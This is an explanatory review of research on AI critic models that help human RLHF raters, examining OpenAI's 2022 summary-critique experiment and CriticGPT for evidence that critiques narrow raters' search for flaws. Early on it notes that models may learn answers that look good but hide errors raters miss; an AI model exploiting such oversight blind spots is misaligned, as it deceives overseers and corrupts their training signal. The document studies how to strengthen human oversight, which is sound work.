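# Do AI critiques narrow what human raters look for?

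## How critic models assist human raters, and what narrowed attention would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers pay raters to score the answers or pick the better of two. A critic is a second model that helps raters by writing a critique of the answer to a question, usually several comments that each point to one alleged flaw. The rater reads the critique next to the answer. Raters who get this help report more flaws, but they may also accept flaws that are not there, and they may search less carefully for flaws that the critique does not mention. This last effect is hard to measure because it concerns flaws that nobody wrote down.

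### From a rater's score to a training signal

Raters cannot read everything a language model produces in training, so developers use their scores to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and predicts the score a rater would give. The language model then writes large numbers of answers, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If raters regularly overlook some kind of error, the reward model has no examples showing that the error should lower the score.

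Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, note that a rater may spend several minutes comparing two answers and produce only one bit of information. That bit does not record any flaw the rater missed. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), describes the likely outcome: models may learn to give answers that look good to people but contain errors that people consistently fail to notice.

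People often miss errors in AI-written text. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 online participants check, without AI help, whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The participants were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Experts also miss errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them.

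### Why a critic should help

The argument for using critics is that people can check a flaw someone else has pointed out by looking in one place, whereas finding it themselves means searching the whole answer. Saunders and colleagues write that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs", and they built test tasks on the same principle. In one task, a model proposes true or false values for the variables of a logical formula, and the critic has to name a clause that those values fail to satisfy. A person can confirm the critic's claim by reading only that clause, but would have to read every clause to establish without help that the answer is correct. When OpenAI tried critiques on summaries, raters found about 50% more flaws. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, OpenAI's later critic for code, outperformed individual people.

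Critiques are not always easier to judge than the answers they address. Saunders and colleagues concede that a question about how to solve climate change may lead to economic questions that are no easier to judge. Even a critique that is easy to check helps only with the flaws it names, and an example from their summarization task shows what can remain. The passage is a story about a quiet king who turns out to be "Minecraft Steve", and the question asks for a summary of the setting. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, then adds two sentences about the king's character and the narrator. According to the critique, the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, which anyone can confirm from the passage. The revised answer adds Minecraft but keeps the material about the king and the narrator, which has little to do with the setting and which the critique did not mention.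 The revision only had to address the critique, so this example is not evidence about raters.

### Three effects of a critique

Suppose a rater reads that answer with that critique beside it. The rater may report the missing video game after overlooking it on a first reading, which is the intended benefit of a critic. If the critic had instead claimed that the passage never mentions a king, the rater might have accepted this hallucinated flaw and wrongly marked the answer down. The rater may also stop looking after finding one valid complaint in the critique, and miss the stray sentences they would have noticed alone. Only this last effect is narrowing, which means that seeing the critique makes a rater less likely to find a flaw it didn't flag. Narrowing can occur even in a rater who carefully rejects false complaints but never looks beyond the flaws the critique lists.

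Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, already had names for both harms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an error of commission as following an aid's incorrect advice, and an error of omission as missing a problem that the aid did not flag. A rater who accepts a hallucinated flaw makes a commission error, and one who misses an unflagged flaw makes an omission error. People also miss flaws without an aid, so narrowing is the increase in missed unflagged flaws over the unaided rate.

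Both errors belong to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that both experts and novices make both kinds of error when decision aids are imperfect, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. Attention was central to their explanation. Much of this research concerned aviation and process control, where operators often handle several tasks at once, whereas a rater has only one. But Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also found the bias in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones in which checking the aid is laborious. Judging a long answer looks more like these diagnostic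 tasks than like monitoring an instrument.

Unlike a bare alert, a critique gives a reason, but evidence is mixed on whether reasons keep people attentive. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias, while greater effort at verification does reduce complacency. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. Good critiques should meet that condition, which may help raters catch hallucinated flaws. It doesn't help with flaws the critique misses, because the rater has no claim to check.

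*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) proposes several ways that an AI-drafted hazard analysis can narrow what the engineers reviewing it look for. The draft sets what counts as a relevant failure, so engineers find it harder to think of hazards outside its categories. They spend most of their effort (60 to 70 percent, by Siddique's estimate) checking the listed items, because that work has a clear end and visible progress, while searching for missing hazards is open-ended. An engineer who does find something the AI left out may doubt the finding and drop it. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes then allow less time for the review. These mechanisms could also apply to raters, who also work through a machine-written list, but Siddique derives them from earlier literature and reports no experiment.

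AI critiques could plausibly have the opposite effect and broaden what raters look for. A critic that catches routine flaws could leave the rater more time to look for others. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people judge critiques of critiques, and suggests that this shifts their attention from specific details to more abstract principles of evaluation and makes the task more tractable. That is also a conjecture about mechanism. Only measurement can show whether a given critic narrows or broadens what raters look for on a given task.

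### Splitting detection into its parts

Aids can do good and harm at once. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed computer aids for clinical decisions and found that most research showed better performance overall, often with a failure to recognize the new errors that the aids introduced. A small formula keeps the two apart. For one kind of flaw, let *c* be the chance that the critic flags it, *a* the chance that the rater keeps a true flag, and *h′* the chance that the assisted rater finds the flaw when the critic has not flagged it. Then

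assisted detection = *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*h′*

The first term counts flaws that the critic points out and the rater then reports. The second counts flaws that the critic does not mention but the rater still finds. An unassisted rater finds the flaw with probability *h*, and narrowing means that *h′* is less than *h*.

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and an unassisted rater finds 50 of them. A critic flags 60, and the rater accepts 54 of those flags. Of the 40 unflagged flaws, the rater now finds only 8, instead of the 20 expected at the unassisted rate. The assisted total is 62, which is 12 more than without the critic, even though the rater's detection rate on unflagged flaws has fallen from 50% to 20%. Without this narrowing, the total would have been 74.

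When *a* is above *h′*, assistance raises total detection only if *c* is greater than (*h* − *h′*)/(*a* − *h′*), which is about 0.43 in the example. If the same critic flags a subtler kind of flaw only one time in ten, and the other values stay the same, the assisted rater finds 27 of 100 such flaws, while an unassisted rater would find 50. The formula has to be applied to each kind of flaw separately, because gains on the kinds that the critic flags often can mask a loss of this size in pooled figures. A reward model may also stop penalizing flaws that raters stop reporting, though whether this shapes later models needs separate evidence.

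Hiring more raters might not make up for narrowed attention. When Jain and colleagues replaced individual unaided ratings with the majority verdict on each sentence, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%. Pooling ratings helps to the extent that people make different mistakes, but raters who have all read the same critique could easily miss the same flaws. Saunders and colleagues warn that human measures of answer quality are especially unreliable when people miss flaws systematically rather than independently.

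For a single reviewer, Siddique's own equation has the same form with *a* set to 1. His illustration assumes an engineer who finds 85% of hazards alone and an AI that finds 65%, with the engineer's search so weakened that *h′* falls to about 0.09. Together they find 68%, well below the engineer alone. He chose these values for plausibility and says plainly that nobody has measured them in safety work. (He puts the break-even point for the AI at 74%, but his own condition gives about 84% with these numbers.)

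*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) provides measurements for a related task. In the study, 120 medical students in their last two years of training prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each case contained one real prescribing error, severe enough that the doctor should avoid the medicine altogether. In some cases the system raised an alert on that error. In others it missed the error and raised a false alert on a safe medicine. In the rest it gave no alerts, and the students knew this.

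With no alerts, the students missed 49.1% of the genuine errors. They missed 8.3% when the system flagged the error and 77.8% when it flagged something else. In the formula, *h* is therefore about 0.51, *a* about 0.92 and *h′* about 0.22, which puts the break-even value of *c* near 0.41. The students also left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of the cases with a false alert, a harm the formula leaves out because it covers only real flaws. They made these mistakes even though the instructions said that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always double-check with the system's built-in drug reference.

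The fall from 0.51 to 0.22 is large, but it cannot be attributed to the missing alert alone, because every unflagged error came with a false alert in the same case. A student may have dealt with the false alert, felt that the case was finished and moved on. A critique that is correct but incomplete might have a milder effect. A critique that includes a hallucinated flaw and omits a serious real one would be closer to what these students faced.

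### What an experiment needs

The prescribing study is still a useful model. To detect narrowing, an experimenter must know what flaws the material contains, either by planting them or by establishing them independently, because otherwise there is no way to tell when a rater has missed one. The critic must leave some of those flaws unflagged, since *h′* is defined only for unflagged flaws. A group without assistance must also judge the same flaws, because critics may well flag the obvious ones and leave the difficult ones. Assisted raters would then do badly on the remainder even if the critique had no effect on their attention. Lyell and colleagues dealt with this by randomly assigning cases to conditions, so that the same error could be flagged for some participants, unflagged for others and shown without alerts to the rest. Such comparisons are rarer than the size of the literature suggests.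 Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported the statistical significance of automation bias against a control condition.

Counting the flaws that raters report cannot show whether their attention has narrowed. A longer list may contain more real flaws, more hallucinated ones or more nitpicks (complaints that are true but trivial), and it leaves out whatever the rater missed. Saunders and colleagues recognized part of this problem in their own experiment, where a rising count could have meant that raters were accepting invalid critiques. They therefore asked the people who had written deliberately misleading summaries to state the flaw they had built in, then checked whether other raters had found it. This guards against rewarding hallucinated flaws. But a built-in flaw counted as found whether the rater took it from the critic or spotted it alone, so the resulting figure is the assisted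 total and does not separate out *h′*.

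## OpenAI's 2022 experiment: summaries judged with model-written critiques

For their experiment with raters, Saunders and colleagues used topic-based summaries, which each cover one aspect of a text, such as a character or the tension in a story. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. Contractors paid hourly by OpenAI wrote questions, answers and about 15,000 critiques of summaries. The researchers then trained a GPT-3-style language model to imitate this work, so the model learned what to criticize from the same pool of people it would later assist.

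The contractors also judged whether each of more than 40,000 model-written critiques was helpful. The model learned to predict these judgments too, and a critique's helpfulness score is the probability the model assigns to it being judged helpful.

### Eight critiques and a button

Each question had three answers. The best model, which also wrote the critiques, produced one. A contractor wrote the other two, an honest answer and a misleading one with a deliberate flaw that readers would struggle to spot. The researchers suggested flaws such as contradicting a hard-to-find part of the text or omitting an important detail that is easy to overlook. Six raters worked on each question, so each answer had one rater with critiques to help and one without. None of them had read the text before. The passages ran from 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) because the researchers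 wanted texts long enough for the help to make a visible difference.

The raters had to write as many different critiques as they could think of, while reading only as much of the text as they needed. The researchers set no time limit but told them to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time. The raters gave each critique a severity, from minor to critical, and a category, such as coverage (missing content), accuracy or coherence. They also rated the answer from 1 to 7, where 7 was perfect.

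Assisted raters saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, ranked from highest to lowest helpfulness score, and they could see the scores. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own form and edit it there. The model had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, so raters could not treat the presence of critiques as evidence of a flaw.

A set of eight critiques did not necessarily point out eight different flaws. One published sample comes from a related test in which the researchers removed duplicates in a similar way. The question was about Noël Oakeshott's family, and the answer mentioned that she had four children. Six of the eight critiques asked for the children's names or pointed out that the answer did not distinguish sons from daughters. Those six also had the highest helpfulness scores, from 0.89 to 0.95, so they would have filled the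 top of a rater's list. When critiques repeat the same omission, more flaws go unflagged. The researchers had tried training the model to write a whole set of critiques at once, which might have reduced this repetition, but went back to single critiques for simplicity. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) sets a stricter standard for people who write critiques of video captions, requiring each critique to identify every error.

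### More complaints, mostly copied

Assisted raters reported about 50% more critiques, and the count rose for all three kinds of answer. Raters found something to criticize in 54% of the model's answers without help and 78% with help, and their average rating of those answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Most of the critiques assisted raters submitted came from the button, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied.

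That low editing rate could mean that the critiques were good enough to submit unchanged, or that raters did not examine them closely. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting annotations that an AI had already filled in, found a weak tendency to under-report errors to save work. People with a favourable view of AI also left more errors uncorrected. In OpenAI's form, a rater could submit the critic's complaint with a click but had to type an original one, so saving work would have meant submitting the critic's complaints instead of writing new ones.

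The largest gains were in minor flaws and in complaints about missing content. Reports of major and critical flaws also rose, and reports of inaccuracies rose modestly. The instructions probably explain some of this pattern, since people who have to write as many critiques as possible will include small ones. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, by contrast, annotators were told to concentrate on errors that affected the final judgement and could leave out minor issues. The order of the list may also have encouraged small complaints, because Saunders and colleagues suspect that their helpfulness score favours nitpicks over severe flaws. They acknowledge that some of the critiques raters found with help were "fairly unimportant or nit-picky".

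Small complaints can still affect ratings. In the ten sample questions the researchers published from this experiment, every rater who reported no flaw gave the answer a 7. One question asked about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. The unassisted rater reported no flaw in the model's answer. The assisted rater copied a critique saying the answer failed to mention that the Treasury is the government's finance department, called this a medium flaw and gave the answer a 5. The critic's helpfulness score for that critique was only 0.17.

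An earlier trial varied the number of critiques. Raters found 0.74 flaws per answer in 6.27 minutes with no critiques, 1.06 in 5.82 minutes with four, and 1.31 in 6.26 minutes with eight. Raters with eight critiques spent about the same time as unassisted raters, but also had to read and check the critiques. Unless the critiques helped them find their way around the text, they had less time to search for flaws themselves. In the main experiment, assistance also made little difference to time once the researchers controlled for the number of critiques found, each of which added about a minute. A former member of the OpenAI team said on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that they were not fully satisfied with this control for time.

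The critic used in 2022 is now outdated. Raters found human-written critiques substantially more helpful than the model's. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) later reported that annotators preferred model critiques to human ones on code with inserted bugs. A current critic would probably flag more flaws and describe them better, so the size of the 2022 gains is a poor guide to what critics can do today. The experiment is still useful for what it shows about raters and how to measure their behaviour.

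### Little effect on choosing between answers

Before asking raters to find flaws, the researchers asked them to pick the better of two answers. They wanted to know whether critiques would bring one person's choices closer to the combined verdict of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while the gains from model-written ones were small and within the noise. Raters made comparisons faster with help, but measuring accuracy took so much labelling that the researchers abandoned the task.

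Using unassisted people as the standard also makes the result hard to interpret. If all five overlook an error and prefer the flawed answer, an assisted rater who notices the error and chooses the other answer is counted as wrong. The assisted rater is also counted as wrong for missing a flaw that the five noticed, which could happen if the critique narrowed the rater's attention. The test could therefore measure harm from narrowing but miss the benefit of finding flaws that people overlook without a critique. Small gains on it do not show that critiques were useless, but the 2022 work still lacks clear evidence that model critiques improved the kind of choice often used to train reward models.

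### Were the extra complaints valid?

OpenAI's announcement counts the extra critiques as extra flaws found, but the researchers checked validity only for the misleading answers. The people who wrote those answers judged whether the other raters' critiques were valid and whether they mentioned the intended flaw, usually just one per answer. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the others.

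| Misleading answers only | Without help | With eight critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Valid and new critiques per answer | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| All critiques per answer (derived) | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Invalid critiques per answer (derived) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The result for intended flaws is the best evidence that the critic helped. Each percentage has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error if the two groups are independent. The relative increase is two thirds, which Saunders and colleagues loosely describe as 50%. The former team member also considered misleading summaries the cleanest evaluation in the paper.

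The share of valid critiques hardly changed, and the researchers took this as reassurance that raters were not accepting worse complaints. But the total number of critiques rose, so the number of invalid ones did too. Dividing the 0.96 valid critiques per answer by the valid share of 0.71 gives 1.35 critiques per answer with help, of which 0.39 were invalid. The same calculation without help gives 0.85 critiques, of which 0.23 were invalid. Invalid critiques rose by about 70%, or one more for every six answers. Help added half a critique per answer overall, and about two thirds of the added critiques were valid.

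These figures depend on the assumption that the percentages and the counts cover the same critiques, which are all those raters wrote about the misleading answers. The paper does not include the totals, but the totals derived here are close to the 0.74 and 1.31 from the earlier trial. The counts of valid critiques have standard errors of 0.07 and 0.09, so the estimates of invalid critiques are also approximate.

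Some of the invalid critiques must have had nothing to do with the critic, since more than a quarter of unassisted complaints also failed the check. The paper does not separate the invalid critiques that raters copied from those they typed. Some may reflect differences in taste between the rater and the person who wrote the answer, rather than hallucinated flaws. When contractors compared critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers.

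Critiques are also easiest to get right on misleading answers, because each contains a deliberate flaw, usually a serious one. The critic also had to find fault with the honest and model-written answers, which may have had fewer flaws, and nobody measured how many of those critiques were valid. The drop in ratings of model answers from 5.6 to 4.9 is therefore hard to interpret. It may be a fair correction of ratings that were too generous, or raters may have marked good answers down for flaws that were not there. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that, without ground truth, a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. They add that raters may have trusted the model's summaries too much.

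### Why raters wrote fewer critiques of their own

The experiment also shows a possible sign of narrowing that the paper does not discuss. Assisted raters submitted about 150 critiques for every 100 from unassisted raters. They copied roughly as many from the critic as unassisted raters wrote in total, so about 100 of the 150 were copies. Assisted raters therefore wrote around 50 themselves, about half as many as unassisted raters did.

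The estimate is rough because "comparable" is imprecise. If copied critiques came to 90 or 110, self-written ones would come to 60 or 40. For the misleading answers, with derived totals of 0.85 and 1.35, the same reasoning gives a fall of about 40%. Raters clearly wrote fewer critiques of their own, but this could have happened in two very different ways.

If the critic's list includes 50 of the 100 flaws that an unassisted rater would have reported, an assisted rater could click on those 50, click on 50 others they would have missed, and type out the 50 that the list leaves out. They would report 150 critiques, 100 of them copied, and miss nothing they would have found alone. If the list includes only 20 of those 100 flaws, the rater could click on those 20 and on 80 they would have missed, then type out only 50 of the other 80 from the original 100. The totals would be the same, but the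 rater would have missed 30 flaws they would have found alone.

The critic's training makes the harmless explanation more plausible. The researchers trained it to imitate contractors' critiques, without reinforcement learning, and remark that it was unlikely to write anything "that no human labeler would have written themselves". Its complaints should therefore often have matched those a rater was about to make, and a rater who saw their own complaint on the list had no reason to type it again. This happened in one sample, where a misleading answer said that soldiers came for a girl's mother when they came for her father. The unassisted rater typed the correction, while the assisted rater copied it from the list.

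The count of valid and new critiques, which appear to describe real flaws other than the intended ones, was 0.24 with help and 0.18 without. The difference of 0.06 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08. The count might be expected to fall if raters had stopped looking beyond the critic's list, but it includes critiques that raters copied, so the critic could have supplied enough new flaws to hide a decline in the raters' own discoveries. The figures rule out a large fall in the total but give little information about flaws that the critic didn't flag.

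The results for intended flaws have the same limitation. If raters accepted every true flag, a critic that flagged only a quarter of the intended flaws would raise detection from 27% to 45%, provided raters kept finding the rest at their usual rate. A critic that flagged 45% of them would produce the same result if raters found none of the others. The paper does not report how many intended flaws the critic flagged. It does report that the model could detect some flaws it failed to put into words, so the list raters saw probably left out some flaws.

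Individual samples give mixed evidence. One question asked about the duties of two offices in Azerbaijan, and the misleading answer wrongly gave the interior ministry responsibility for preventing crimes by judges. The unassisted rater missed this but complained that the answer left out other duties of both offices. The assisted rater reported only a critique about the judges, copied from the model. In another case, the model's answer said the narrator of a story walks to a cart. The unassisted rater noticed that she runs, called this a major inaccuracy and gave the answer a 4. The assisted rater submitted only the critic's vague remark about extraneous information, as a minor flaw, and gave the answer a 6.

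In a third case, help seems to have broadened the search. An unassisted rater found nothing wrong with the model's answer about asynchronous programming, which lets a program switch between tasks. The assisted rater copied one small complaint and typed two that were more substantial. But in every case the two raters were different people who might have disagreed anyway. The researchers also drew these samples only from questions where every assisted rater had copied at least one critique.

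The released dataset could allow a closer test of narrowing than the published averages do. It contains the critiques each assisted rater saw, the critiques they copied or wrote, and the intended flaws. An analyst could pick out the misleading answers where none of the eight critiques mentioned the intended flaw, then compare how often assisted and unassisted raters found it. A lower rate among assisted raters would be direct evidence of narrowing. However, the sample may be too small to reveal a moderate effect. Judging by the published standard errors, there were probably roughly 80 to 100 misleading answers. If the critiques missed the intended flaw in 60 of them, a fall in detection from 27% without help to 13% with help would be just under two standard errors.

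A broader version could start with the unassisted raters' complaints. For each complaint missing from the critic's list, the analyst would check whether the assisted rater made it too. That would give many more cases, but someone would have to judge separately which complaints were valid, and the analyst would need a second group of unassisted raters to measure how often two people find the same flaw without help.

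No published reanalysis of this kind seems to exist. *RL4F* (2023) covered topic-based summarization with human-written critiques, but it tested how well GPT-3 could use critiques to repair summaries. The effect of critiques on raters' own searching in the 2022 experiment therefore remains unmeasured, though much of the necessary data has been public since the 2022 paper appeared.

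## CriticGPT: code judged with a critic trained on planted bugs

Two years after the summarization experiment, OpenAI tested critics on computer code, using a stronger model and a more reliable record of the flaws in each answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by Nat McAleese and colleagues, describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review Python code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT learned through RLHF from contractors' ratings of critiques, whereas the 2022 critic had learned by imitating critiques that contractors wrote.

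In one published example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was meant to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted that line and pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, which is a real security hole. It also commented on other lines, but the researchers say it overstated how serious those problems were.

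### Planting bugs the critic sometimes misses

To create a training example, a contractor took a question and ChatGPT's answer from OpenAI's data, edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, and then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. In the paper's illustration, the original code makes several separate empty lists, and the contractor rewrites one line so that it makes several references to a single list. The program looks much the same, but changing one list now changes all the others.

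The researchers asked contractors to test each bug on a critic and to plant a trickier one if the critic caught it in all three attempts. They did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for critics and the researchers to find. They replaced the critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

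The same contractor next compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one built from the contractor's description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated flaw. They also gave each critique an overall rating. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

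One of the researchers' reasons for planting bugs relates directly to narrowing. With unaltered code, they write, contractors "may struggle to spot important issues that critiques miss". Contractors can check a complaint that a critique makes, but they can mark the critique down for an omission only if they find the omitted bug. Planting a bug solves this for one flaw per answer, because the contractor already knows what a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed with each other more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on ratings of unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings were the cause.

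The method also made the critic depend on the kinds of bug that contractors thought to plant. CriticGPT performed better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural errors, and the researchers observed that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. For those types, *c* in the earlier formula is low, so detection depends mostly on *h′*, the rater's own search, and narrowing would do the most harm. Asking contractors for bugs that the current critic misses helps counter these omissions, but it can only add bugs they are able to invent. The researchers also did not investigate errors spread over many lines, which are hard to quote and explain in one comment.

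### How the search sets the length of a critique

CriticGPT on its own tended to write cautious critiques, with few false complaints and more omissions. To get longer ones without retraining it, the researchers added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. The program makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the answer, and the critic writes four alternative critiques from there. The reward model picks the best two. The program removes the ending from each and makes the critic quote another passage, again with four alternatives. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, four from the first round and eight from each of the others. The program then chooses the critique with the highest value of

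reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages

In an invented example, one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another quotes four and scores only 0.4 because the extra comments are doubtful. With a bonus of 0.2 per quoted passage, the shorter critique wins by 1.4 to 1.2. With a bonus of 0.4, the longer one wins by 2.0 to 1.8. In effect, the bonus sets how much reward a critique can lose for each extra comment and still be chosen.

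A larger bonus raises recall, because a longer list is more likely to include any given bug. It also lowers precision, because the added comments are more often nitpicks or hallucinated flaws. The researchers tried four bonus sizes, which produced averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used the one that averaged four for most of their results. They say they do not know which balance is best for raters. Finding out would mean collecting a separate set of RLHF data at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

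The length of a critique could affect narrowing in two opposite ways. A long critique flags more of the flaws but gives the rater more to check, leaving less time to look for others. A short one leaves more time, but the rater may take its shortness as a sign that little is wrong. To choose between them, the researchers would have needed to know how *h′* changes with critique length, which they did not measure.

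### Critics, people and both together

The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs held out of training and on natural errors in ChatGPT's code that an earlier rater had caught and described. The natural errors were easier to find and less severe on average. On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more of these bugs than people did. On natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

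The reviewers in this comparison came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. The researchers attribute the reviewers' lower scores mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They accept that some people could surely outperform the critics. If short reviews were the main problem, better pay or clearer instructions might also have raised the unassisted score.

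Contractors who had CriticGPT's help wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their rate of nitpicks and hallucinated flaws was higher than that of people alone and lower than that of CriticGPT alone. The researchers stress that these teams did better than CriticGPT could at any length setting, because CriticGPT would have had to leave out more real problems to get its spurious complaints down to the team's rate. The people improved CriticGPT's critiques mainly by removing complaints, but they did not remove enough to match the precision of unassisted contractors, so some false or trivial complaints from CriticGPT probably got through. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated flaws.

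That announcement also says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure measures preference. A second contractor preferred the assisted critique to an unassisted one in 60.4% of cases, where two equally good sets would score 50%. The paper's range of 58.0% to 62.8% is a 69% confidence interval, about half as wide as the usual 95% one, but the result is still clearly above chance. It shows that assisted contractors wrote critiques their colleagues liked better, but it does not show that assisted contractors scored answers more accurately.

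The researchers did try to measure accuracy directly, using hard programming-contest problems with tests that can establish whether a solution works. They paired a solution that passed with one that failed and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Some contractors also saw a critique of each solution, but the critiques made no significant difference. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so the researchers had to sample many attempts to find a correct one, while each solution got just one critique, from an early critic without the search procedure. They suspect that this imbalance left the critic too weak to spot the bugs. As in the 2022 comparison task, critiques showed no clear benefit for the kind of judgement that RLHF often relies on. The researchers assume that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but warn that critics may bring new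 biases into the labels.

### A form that was already filled in

How contractors received the critique may matter as much as its contents. The researchers pasted CriticGPT's comments into each contractor's response form before the contractor began. Contractors could keep, reword or delete these comments, or add their own. They often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but less often reworded them or added new ones.

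In 2022, raters started with an empty form and had to click on a complaint to copy it. In 2024, the form already contained the critic's entire list, so a contractor who changed nothing would submit all of it. Deleting a bad comment was quick once the contractor had judged it, but adding one meant searching the code for something the critic had missed and then explaining it. The form therefore steered contractors towards the comments already in it. The many deletions suggest that contractors read those comments critically, but they don't rule out narrowing, which would produce a low number of additions.

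The same thing would happen if contractors had nothing to add, which may also explain why the 2022 raters typed fewer critiques. CriticGPT found more planted bugs than unassisted contractors did, and their reviews were short, so the counts of kept and added comments cannot show whether contractors searched less.

The comprehensiveness result narrows the possibilities a little. In the earlier formula, the critic alone detects a share *c* of flaws, while the assisted rater detects *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*h′*. If the two totals are equal, then

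(1 − *c*)·*h′* = *c*·(1 − *a*)

Contractors find just enough missed flaws to replace the true flags they delete. Suppose the critic flags 60% of flaws. If contractors keep every true flag, they must be finding none of the flaws the critic missed, which would be severe narrowing unless they could not have found those flaws on their own. If they find 30% of the missed flaws, they must be deleting 20% of the true flags. They might then be searching as well as ever but deleting too many good comments. This is only a rough guide, because contractors rated the comprehensiveness of whole critiques, while this calculation counts individual flaws. The two explanations call for different remedies. If contractors are deleting good comments, the critic needs to give better evidence for its claims. If they have stopped searching, better evidence for the listed flaws would not help, and it might be better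 to show them the critique only after they have written their own.

OpenAI seems to have had the data to tell these apart with the same test that the 2022 dataset would allow. Each answer in the set of natural errors had a known bug, and OpenAI had critiques of those answers from contractors working with and without help. The paper reports no such test. Outsiders cannot run it because the answers came from the data used to train the production version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not release them.

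### A second look at "flawless" answers

The researchers also tested whether CriticGPT could find flaws that people had missed. They took a large number of ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code, and had CriticGPT critique each one without the search procedure. When a critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

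The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, while the 6% has no such restriction, so the two figures don't show that a critique makes people four times as likely to notice a hidden flaw. If CriticGPT found a problem in a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the whole, the same share that contractors found without help. The critic would still have saved a lot of work, since people would have had to look at only a quarter of the answers, but it would not have increased the number of flaws found. The paper does not report how many of the answers CriticGPT criticized, so the size of any increase is unknown.

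The two groups also did different tasks. Contractors with a critique judged whether the problem it described was serious, while those without one rated the answer from scratch. A confident complaint can lead people to mark an answer down for a hallucinated flaw or a nitpick, and the researchers did not check the downgraded answers against an independent standard. In a fairer test, they would use only answers that CriticGPT criticized, show the critique to a random half of the second raters, and have experts judge which downgrades were right.

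Even that test would cover only flaws named in the critique. The 24% would be the same whether or not contractors noticed other problems in these answers. The researchers also found they could use the reward model to choose which answers to check again. Answers whose critiques scored highly were more likely to have a real problem, and the critiques were less likely to be hallucinated. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it adds a second way attention could narrow. If the critic misses a kind of flaw, answers with that flaw rank lower and may never get a second rater.

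### From helping raters to reviewing code

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was starting to build similar models into its RLHF labelling. Its publications from 2025 and 2026 describe a related product for working programmers rather than labellers, an automatic reviewer in Codex, the company's coding agent. It reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) presented a version of GPT-5 trained for this work. The model can read the whole codebase and run the code and its tests, and experienced engineers judged its comments less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

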